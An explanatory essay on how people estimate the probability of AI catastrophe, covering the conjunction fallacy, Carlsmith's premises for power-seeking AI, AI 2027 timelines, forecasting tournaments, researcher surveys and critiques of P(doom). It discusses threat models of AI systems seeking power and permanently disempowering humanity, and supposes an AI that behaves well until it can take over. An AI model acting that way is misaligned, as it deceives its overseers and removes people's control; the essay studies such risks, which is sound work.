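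People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than a less detailed version of it. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared a lot about social justice as a philosophy student. The two psychologists asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

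Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways of ruling out the possibility that the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When they spelled out that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When another group had to choose which description to bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller. Training in statistics helped, but 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses got a version of the question wrong.

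Knowing the subject didn't prevent the error either. Tversky and Kahneman gave similar questions to 103 doctors. In one question, a patient had a blood clot in the lung, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five cases like this, an average of 91% of answers ranked the typical and rare symptoms together as more likely than the rare symptom alone.

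The experiment that bears most directly on catastrophes took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters rated the detailed chain of events more than three times as likely as one of its parts. Students made the same mistake about floods. They gave a 2.2% chance to a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and 3.1% to an equally deadly flood caused by an earthquake in California.

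No forecaster contradicted himself, because each saw only one version of the question. Those who saw only the suspension may have put it too low because they couldn't think of anything that would cause it. In that case, the story about Poland was a useful reminder to the other group, and 0.14% was the worse estimate. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth. A scenario can therefore make people overestimate a danger or correct an estimate that was too low.

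### Why detail persuades

Tversky and Kahneman think that people often judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist, so adding feminism to the description makes it fit her better. Causal links similarly make stories about the future seem more likely. It is easier to estimate how likely a break in relations would be if Russia invaded Poland than to estimate how likely both events are. The first estimate is high, and it raises the second.

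To test this, they asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. 58% chose the longer description. They then asked another group about two unrelated men, and the longer description was now that the first had had a heart attack and the second was over 55. Only 29% chose it. Heart attacks and men over 55 were as common as before, so the connection between age and heart attacks had made the longer description attractive.

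Scenario writers can mislead people without meaning to, because adding a plausible cause or motive makes a story more coherent, and so more convincing, but less likely to be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic people in the field, makes this point in *Burdensome Details*, where he warns of futurists who might spin "unconscionably plausible and detailed future histories".

### Many routes to the same loss

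People underestimate the probability of outcomes that can happen in many different ways. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a careful plan, which seems safe because each possible problem is unlikely, even though any one problem would make it fail.

The chance that at least one of several things happens is 1 minus the chance that none of them does. If there are ten independent routes to a catastrophe and each has a 5% chance of happening, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance of a catastrophe is therefore about 40%, so it would be a mistake to conclude that a catastrophe is improbable because each route to it is. In the same way, a person can doubt both of Coxon's examples and still think the general danger is likely.

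Both calculations assume independence, which is rare in practice. Suppose the ten details in the story all depend on how fast AI improves. Each detail is 98% likely if AI improves quickly and 62% likely if it improves slowly. If the two speeds are equally likely, each detail is still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all ten are true rises from 11% to 41%.

A shared cause has the opposite effect on the ten routes. Suppose none of them can happen unless someone builds an AI that is able and inclined to overpower humanity. There is a 10% chance that someone builds one, and if they do, each route has a 50% chance of happening. Each route is still 5% likely overall, but the chance of at least one happening falls from 40% to just under 10%.

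| | Independent | Shared cause | All or none happen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten details at 80%: chance that all are true | 11% | 41% | 80% |
| Ten routes at 5%: chance that at least one happens | 40% | 10% | 5% |

If the routes exclude each other, so that at most one can happen, their chances simply add up to 50%.

In the example with a shared cause, listing more routes makes almost no difference, because the danger is already just under 10% and can never exceed 10%. Ruling one out also changes little. If a biologist proves that AI could never design a deadly virus, the other nine routes still keep the danger just under 10%. But if an engineer shows that an AI able and inclined to overpower humanity is only half as likely as people thought, the danger falls to about 5%. People tend to give too much attention to whether a particular weapon would work and too little to the conditions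 that every route needs.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to set out those shared conditions and give each a probability. He estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he considered can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. The probability he gives each condition assumes that all the earlier ones are met.

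| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
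| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith also gave reasons for doubt. Companies might not need AI systems that plan if collections of specialised tools can do the work. A disaster that caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would be terrible but very far from the loss of all human power, and it might frighten governments into acting.

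Because each credence assumes the earlier premises, multiplying them gives the right answer even if the premises are closely related. But the result's accuracy depends on the credences, which Carlsmith called unstable. With low and high values for the premises, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five credences raises the total from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten points lowers it to 1.8%.

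In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI would not be enough to explain that rise if it affected only his first premise, that these systems will be possible by 2070. Even if that premise were certain, his original figures for the other premises would give 7.9%.

### When multiplying goes wrong

Yudkowsky thinks this way of estimating tends to give numbers that are too low, and he calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith discusses the objection and accepts much of it.

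One difficulty is estimating each premise as though the earlier ones had come true. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage by 2050 even though everyone had years of warning, that would be strong evidence that governments and companies are bad at controlling AI. Anyone who estimates the next premise with today's governments in mind will probably underestimate the chance that the damage can spread.

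People are also reluctant to give very high probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80% for any step will give a ten-step argument a probability of 11% or less, even if every step is practically certain. If the true probability of each step is 98%, the probability of the whole argument is 82%.

Finally, a catastrophe might happen without one of the steps. For instance, someone could build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith agrees that this makes his total a lower bound, and says he would add a percentage point or two.

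Carlsmith defends splitting the argument into steps because some events really do require many conditions, and a person who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly, or from only one or two premises, can easily overlook how many. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises: that the systems can be built (65%), that safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones (35%), and that the dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). Multiplying these again gives just under 5%. He admits that this isn't much of a check, because he was already used to thinking about the original six premises.

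A better check is to give the three premises to someone who disagrees. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, the researcher who stopped saving for retirement, gave them credences of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He added that even this seemed a bit low, partly because he might have fallen for the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares and Carlsmith used the same three stages, so the number of stages can't explain why their totals differ by a factor of about 17. They disagree mostly about the last two premises, which concern how AI systems will behave and how well people will respond. The largest gap is on the last premise, to which Soares gives 95% and Carlsmith 20%.

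Soares also objects to the overall shape of Carlsmith's argument. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, written under his online name, So8res (2022), he puts the chance of ruin from AGI in our lifetimes above 90%. "Disjunctive" means that any one of several things would be enough to cause ruin. He thinks most possible futures end in ruin and that survival requires many things to go right.

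If survival requires ten independent successes and each has an 80% chance, humanity has an 11% chance of surviving. This is the same arithmetic as in the ten-detail story, but used to argue for doom, and it can go wrong in the same ways. A success that looks necessary may have a substitute. The successes may also not be independent, since a world careful enough to manage the first five is probably more likely than average to manage the rest. Someone who never assigns a probability above 80% will overestimate the danger here, whereas the same habit would make them underestimate it in Carlsmith's version.

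*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, makes a narrower claim of this kind about whether an AI that is good at science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. It argues that such an AI might have an advantage in speed, mathematics, or several other things, and that any one of these could be enough. The argument is sound in form because the advantages are real alternatives, but it supports only one part of the case for ruin. An AI that outperforms humans is dangerous only if it also acts against them and they can't stop it.

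The multiple-stage objection applies to an estimate if the catastrophe could still happen without one of the steps and the estimate leaves out that possibility, which makes the total too low. If every step is necessary and every credence assumes the earlier steps, the product is correct however many steps there are. A disjunctive argument needs a different check, which is whether a single condition would block all the routes. For AI, obvious candidates are that nobody builds the dangerous systems or that engineers learn to make them safe. Soares thinks both are very unlikely. He may be right, but he has to show it with evidence about engineering and politics, because the number of ways to fail doesn't show how likely either condition is.

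### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario of recent years, shows how easily readers mistake a story for a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. It describes in detail how AI could begin to automate AI research and then improve very rapidly, with AGI arriving in 2027.

In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains how he and his co-authors wrote the scenario. For the broad questions, such as whether the AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, they tried to choose the answer they thought most likely. They then had to fill in details that they knew were individually unlikely, such as what goals the AIs would end up with. Lifland recalls giving the goals they chose a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If it was 15%, and the story had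 only three other independent details at 50% each, the chance of getting all four right would be about 2%.

The date was unlikely too. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay that the scenario's authors wrote with two of their critics, gives the scenario authors' medians for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Each median is the date by which that person thinks there is a 50% chance that strong AGI will have arrived. When *AI 2027* came out, the median was 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Larsen. By November 2025, it had moved to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. In the essay, they and the two critics agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

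They could still honestly choose 2027, because the most likely single year can come well before the median. Suppose someone gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 13% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031, with the rest spread thinly over later years. For that person, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is an 85% chance that AGI will not arrive then. The median is 2031, when the running total first passes 50%.

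Many readers took 2027 as a confident prediction, which was always likely with the year in the scenario's title. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes coverage in The Guardian, The Independent, Inc and the Daily Mirror. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline". The project, whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland, says several newspapers also compared 2027, which had been the most likely year, with newer median forecasts. This made Kokotajlo's forecast appear to move three years, from 2027 to 2030, when his median had moved by only two. The project accepts some responsibility because it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently, and it has added a paragraph about its uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

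Dates for different milestones are also easy to confuse. In April 2025, Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, a year before his median for AGI. Comparing his old date for the coder with his new date for AGI would make the delay look a year longer than the one he announced.

The forecasts have moved in both directions. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030, and Lifland's was January 2035. Later in 2026 the project again forecast earlier dates, but its latest forecasts assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically possible, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier medians. All these changes are small compared with those before *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018 and had fallen to 2027 by the end of 2022, while Lifland's was 2060 as recently as 2021.

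If 2027 ends without AGI, the person in the example should lower their credence in AGI by the end of 2031 from 53% to about 45%, because outcomes to which they had given a 15% probability will have been ruled out. Some people will say that the whole worry has been refuted, but a drop of this size hardly affects whether a government should train people to test AI systems. Someone who had been nearly certain that AGI would arrive in 2027 would have much more to explain.

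### What one scenario is good for

Tversky and Kahneman warn against using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities, but they say a scenario can help people imagine an outcome, show that it is feasible, and set a limit on their estimates. Someone who gives *AI 2027* a 2% chance of being broadly right must give the general danger at least a 2% chance, because the danger includes the scenario. They then have to estimate how much other routes to the danger add to that figure.

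Writing a scenario also makes the author commit to particulars. Lifland and his colleagues had to choose a specific goal for their AIs, which meant asking what goals training would produce. Someone who says only that AI might go badly can avoid that question, and only the catastrophe itself would show whether they were right.

Military planners have long used scenarios without expecting them to come true. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat forecasts of AGI the same way. They think officials should spend less time debating exact probabilities and more time preparing for plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and for which governments are not ready. They compare this with planning for a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like the one on 11 September 2001. The advice is sensible, but someone still has to think about probability to decide which scenarios are plausible,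 and even experts can get this wrong. Those in Istanbul found an invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations more plausible than the break alone.

Preparing for only one scenario can also make another one worse. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) gives the example of who should have access to powerful AI. A government that mainly fears criminal misuse or AI escaping human control might restrict the best models to a few trusted companies and agencies, and keep AI research secret. But those restrictions could give a small group what it needs to seize power using AI. A government that mainly fears such a takeover should instead spread access widely and force companies to be open about how they use AI themselves.

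## What forecasts of AI catastrophe can and cannot show

Planners who use scenarios still have to judge how likely an AI catastrophe is in general. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so researchers have asked people for their opinions through a forecasting tournament, surveys of thousands of AI researchers, and expert panels. Most recently, they have also asked AI systems. The answers differ so much that some critics think governments should ignore them.

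### A tournament of forecasters and experts

In June 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The rest were superforecasters, people who had already proved accurate on shorter-range questions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the four-stage process, in which participants spent four months forecasting and arguing. The organisers gave them incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

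The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, as Andrew Lohn reports in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026). The median expert put it at 3%, according to a machine-written summary on the Longterm Wiki. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about the long-run threat from AI. Neither group persuaded the other to change its views much in four months of discussion.

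That is odd, because learning that a well-informed person disagrees with you is a reason to move towards their view. But each side could find a reason to discount the other. Experts might think that a good record of forecasting elections or oil prices doesn't show an ability to forecast an unprecedented technology, while superforecasters might think that people who choose to study extinction were already worried about it. Both suspicions are reasonable, and nobody can settle them by waiting until 2100.

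The tournament also included short-term questions, which made it possible to compare the accuracy of experts and superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall. But both underestimated how fast AI would improve, the superforecasters more than the experts. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the advances in AI that later happened, while superforecasters had given them 9.7%, according to the Longterm Wiki summary.

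The experts' record on these advances doesn't show that they are right about extinction. Looking only at advances that happened favors forecasters who give high probabilities. Someone who had given 90% to every advance on the list, including those that never came, would look best. The advances also aren't independent evidence. One event with those two probabilities favors the experts by about 2.5 to 1, and four independent events would favor them by about 40 to 1. But if AI improves quickly, it tends to pass many milestones at once, so four advances may provide little more evidence than one.

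Faster AI progress would also explain only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by assuming a 50% chance that dangerously capable AI arrives by 2100 and a 0.76% chance of extinction if it does. If she became certain it would arrive, her estimate would rise to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' 3%. To raise it further, she would have to change her mind about how such an AI would behave and how well people would respond, and AI benchmark scores are weak evidence about either.

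### A disagreement of 250 times

Lohn also describes a study of two groups that disagreed even more. The sceptics put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at 25%, 250 times as high.

The groups relied on different precedents. The concerned group pointed to more intelligent species that had driven less intelligent ones to extinction. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow, which would presumably give people time to react. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use.

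Philosophers use the term "model uncertainty" for doubt about whether the argument or model behind a probability is sound. This doubt alone can cause very large disagreements. Suppose that the main argument for catastrophe, if sound, makes a catastrophe 50% likely, and that there is almost no danger if it is unsound. Someone who thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound should then put the probability of catastrophe at about 25%. To arrive at 0.1% instead, they would have to think the argument has only about a 1 in 500 chance of being sound.

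Both positions are hard to defend. A long argument about an unprecedented technology can go wrong in places that nobody has noticed, so one in two is a lot of trust to place in it. But for 1 in 500 to be right, the sceptic would have to be able to reject 500 arguments as good as this one and be wrong about only one. Few people have judged abstract arguments that reliably. A sceptic who thinks she might be wrong about one in fifty should put the chance of catastrophe at 1%.

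### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, gives the main figures. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, received replies from about one in ten, and analysed 1,580 of those replies. It asked how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. About half gave an answer of at least 10%.

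The commentator Richard Hanania notes that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and another quarter were 25% or higher. He writes that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but these experts can't agree on anything. He is right that they don't agree on a number, but about three-quarters of them gave at least 1%, which is well above the risk of fire that leads people to buy insurance.

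The mean forecast is more relevant to a decision than the median, which journalists usually quote. The median doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are. If an official thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, her estimate should be the average of their answers, which is 18%. But she may have good reason to trust some respondents more than others.

The question also had no deadline, which the cost–loss rule requires. A 10% chance spread evenly over twenty years is about 0.53% a year, just enough to justify a precaution with a threshold of 0.5% a year. Spread over a hundred years, it is about 0.11% a year, well below that threshold.

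Another difficulty is that nine in ten of the invited researchers did not answer. In response to the concern that less worried people dropped out of the 2023 survey, AI Impacts's *FAQ* says that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and that four versions of the extinction question gave similar medians. This is a good answer about people who started the survey, but it doesn't cover those who never did. If researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the others, they would make up about 34% of those invited, not the 51% found among respondents. The bias could also run the other way. Portfolio reports that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less.

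Wording can change the answers too. In the latest survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so it's hard to see why the dates should be 56 years apart. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the extinction question in the 2023 survey. The four versions of that question produced similar medians, which is some defence, though the answers could still be wrong.

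In smaller polls, the estimated risk depends heavily on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. Most of that difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event, though the organisers also added to the question a condition that AI development continues unimpeded. In the Nordic countries, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg put the risk between 60% and 80%. Others thought it was low, and a third group said that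 nobody knows enough to estimate it.

The individual figures in the news are even harder to compare. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* covers video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. The people who made the videos admit that they approached their own contacts and that safety researchers are overrepresented. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, but *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that he was assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought there was an even chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger, his overall figure would be 35%.

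A high estimate of the risk doesn't show what a researcher worries about most or wants done. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned that AI will make it easier to spread false information, while 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can be alarmed by a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about the problems she meets at work. The researchers also split almost evenly on the pace of AI development, with 34% wanting it faster, 34% wanting it slower and 29% preferring the current pace.

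### Expert panels and AI forecasters

Since its tournament, FRI has set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly asks the same experts for forecasts. We will be able to check many of these forecasts within a few years. For example, the experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast is 10%. Portfolio adds that the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert also expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. By 2030 we will know whether the experts, the public or the companies were closest on working hours. That will give us a reason to trust one group more on the speed of AI, but not much reason to trust its forecasts of extinction.

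Interpreting a forecast of catastrophe requires knowing what counts as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes another panel, a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. They thought that if the world carries on as usual, 18 of the risks each have more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe by 2030. But their examples of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, a threshold lower than the cost of Hurricane Katrina. If the 18 risks were independent, there would be at least an 85% chance of one or more such catastrophes by 2030. The experts may believe that, or they may think that many of the risks are the same event under different names.

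*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 models from 33 developers, when asked the AI Impacts question, put the risk at 10%, the same as the human researchers' latest median. This agreement is very weak evidence for the estimate, because the models learned from much of the same text, including reports of earlier surveys, and so mostly repeat shared sources rather than provide independent estimates.

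The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which Harford describes and Tetlock is part of, uses AI forecasters more usefully by having them estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a disaster that size from any cause, including war and disease, at 8.5% by 2050. The smaller disasters should be common enough to test the forecasters' accuracy.

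Small disasters are useful for forecasting large ones to the extent that they have the same causes. Small cyberattacks are probably a guide to larger ones. But if the main danger is an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over, there may be few small disasters beforehand, and a good record of forecasting them would give false reassurance about forecasts of a takeover.

The main estimates are easy to confuse when they appear without their definitions.

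| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| Tournament experts | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Sceptical group | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.1% |
| Concerned group | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power | None | 10% (median), 18.3% (mean) |
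| AI forecasters | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | 2050 | Under 5% |

### The case against using these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. They republished their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, in October 2026 because they thought P(doom) was influencing public debate more than ever and the numbers were no more rigorous than before. They object that people hear a number and assume a tested method produced it, when it may be only a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor write that you would ask to see the evidence if two people announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. They support forecasting in general and don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel.

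Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are only three ways to convince a sceptic that a probability is right. One is induction, which means counting how often something has happened in similar cases. A car insurer, for example, looks at past accidents among drivers of the same age in the same city. Statisticians call such a group of cases a reference class, and choosing one always takes judgment. For car accidents, a different choice might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice matters more for a political event, such as Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015. People could have compared that with failed negotiations, with countries leaving treaties, or with forced changes of currency.

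Narayanan and Kapoor think no reference class is close enough to extinction from AI. People have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties. In the 250-fold disagreement, the concerned group took its precedent from extinct species and the sceptical group from slow social change, and they had no record they could use to choose between the two.

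Another way to arrive at a probability is to deduce it from a reliable theory. Sherlock Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact in a similar way because they know the laws of motion and have records of past impacts. Nobody has such a theory of how AI, companies and governments will affect one another over several decades. Carlsmith's six premises have the form of a deduction, but the probabilities he multiplied were his own judgments.

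The remaining basis for a forecast is subjective judgment, which a sceptic can check only by asking whether the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good record on other questions is enough, and there is a mathematical reason to agree. A forecaster can have an excellent record and still be very wrong about rare disasters because, as with the flood forecasts, scores barely differ between one low probability and another. Someone who always says 1% for events that happen one time in a thousand is wrong by a factor of ten, but this makes her average Brier score worse by only 0.00008.

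Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly has to explain why to the people who lose by it, and it can't do that by citing a forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe.

### What the forecasters can answer

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-term outcome are hard to find. The paper still aims to improve the questions and explanations that forecasters produce. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, has called a 10% estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe "not unreasonable", but added that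 nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

A government that declines to state a probability of catastrophe still acts on some estimate of it. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of catastrophe is above 3%. A government that rejects it because the danger is too speculative is acting as if the chance were below 3%. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion, and governments are right not to. But nobody has a reference class, a theory or a track record for alien invasions either. Officials ignore the possibility because they think it is extremely unlikely, which is a rough probability estimate.

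This reply has limits. Rejecting the precaution shows only that the government acts as if the chance is below 3%, which is far from a precise forecast. The government may also have rejected it for another reason, such as the cost to people who did not agree to pay it. Narayanan and Kapoor can also accept that everyone has some rough estimate but deny that it is enough to justify coercion.

The disagreement is then about who has to justify themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state must justify restricting what companies do. Someone who fears AI could answer that the companies are exposing everyone else to a danger that reasonable people can also refuse. The principle applies much less to public funding for testing AI systems, which restricts nobody, so a government could accept all of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about freedom and still pay for tests.

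Using numbers also helps people see how much they disagree. If the sceptical and concerned groups had both said that AI "could pose serious risks", they might have thought they agreed. But people can make a good forecast and still be asking the wrong question. Harford describes a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The forecast may have been accurate, but the planners hadn't asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles.

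An essay in Breakthrough Journal similarly argues for studying the routes to catastrophe instead of debating P(doom). Its example is a 2025 RAND study of human extinction, which ruled out nuclear war as a route because there aren't enough warheads to kill everyone. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people, and anyone who looked only at the probability of extinction would miss that risk.

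### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks the trouble with forecasts of AI catastrophe comes from using one number for two kinds of uncertainty. The result of rolling an ordinary die is uncertain because the roll is random. If you haven't seen what is on the sides, you are also uncertain because you lack knowledge. He thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is of this second kind.

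He asks the reader to imagine a six-sided die with only three sides visible. One has a star on it and two are blank. There are three sensible answers to how strongly we should expect a star:

- At least one side in six has a star, so the evidence in favor amounts to 1/6, or about 17%. Lohn calls this Belief.
- One of the three visible sides has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3, or about 33%.
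- Two sides are certainly blank, but the other four could all have stars, so the evidence leaves room for 4/6, or about 67%. Lohn calls this Plausibility.

The 1/3 depends on assuming that the hidden sides are like the visible ones. Someone who thinks each hidden side is as likely to have a star as to be blank would say 5/12, or about 42%. Belief and Plausibility can be calculated without either assumption.

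To apply the idea to AI, Lohn divides an expert's judgment into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I, which is everything except N. The probability is C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, so the probability is 1/3.

Very different states of knowledge can therefore produce the same probability.

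| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who is almost wholly ignorant | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |
| Possible sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Possible concerned person | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

Two experts could both tell a journalist that P(doom) is 25%. The first has weighed all the evidence and found three times as much against catastrophe as for it. The second has hardly any evidence, so a tiny amount of new evidence against catastrophe would lower her estimate to about 17%. A government should treat these estimates differently, because research could easily change the second expert's mind.

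The last two rows show that people whose probabilities differ by a factor of 250 could have the same evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how strong the case against it is and how much is unknown. Lohn doesn't claim this explains the real disagreement. He thinks the concerned group probably had more evidence for catastrophe in mind, but nobody asked the questions that would show it. Lohn wants officials who are given a probability by an expert to also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

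The answers also affect how to combine experts' judgments. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each judgment is ignorance, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, and their combined Belief is 32% (1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32). If the rest is evidence against a catastrophe, one standard method gives a combined figure of only 4.2%. Another method treats their conflict as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn admits that getting such different results from different methods is a serious weakness, and that an expert's statement about the strength of evidence may be no more accurate than a stated probability.

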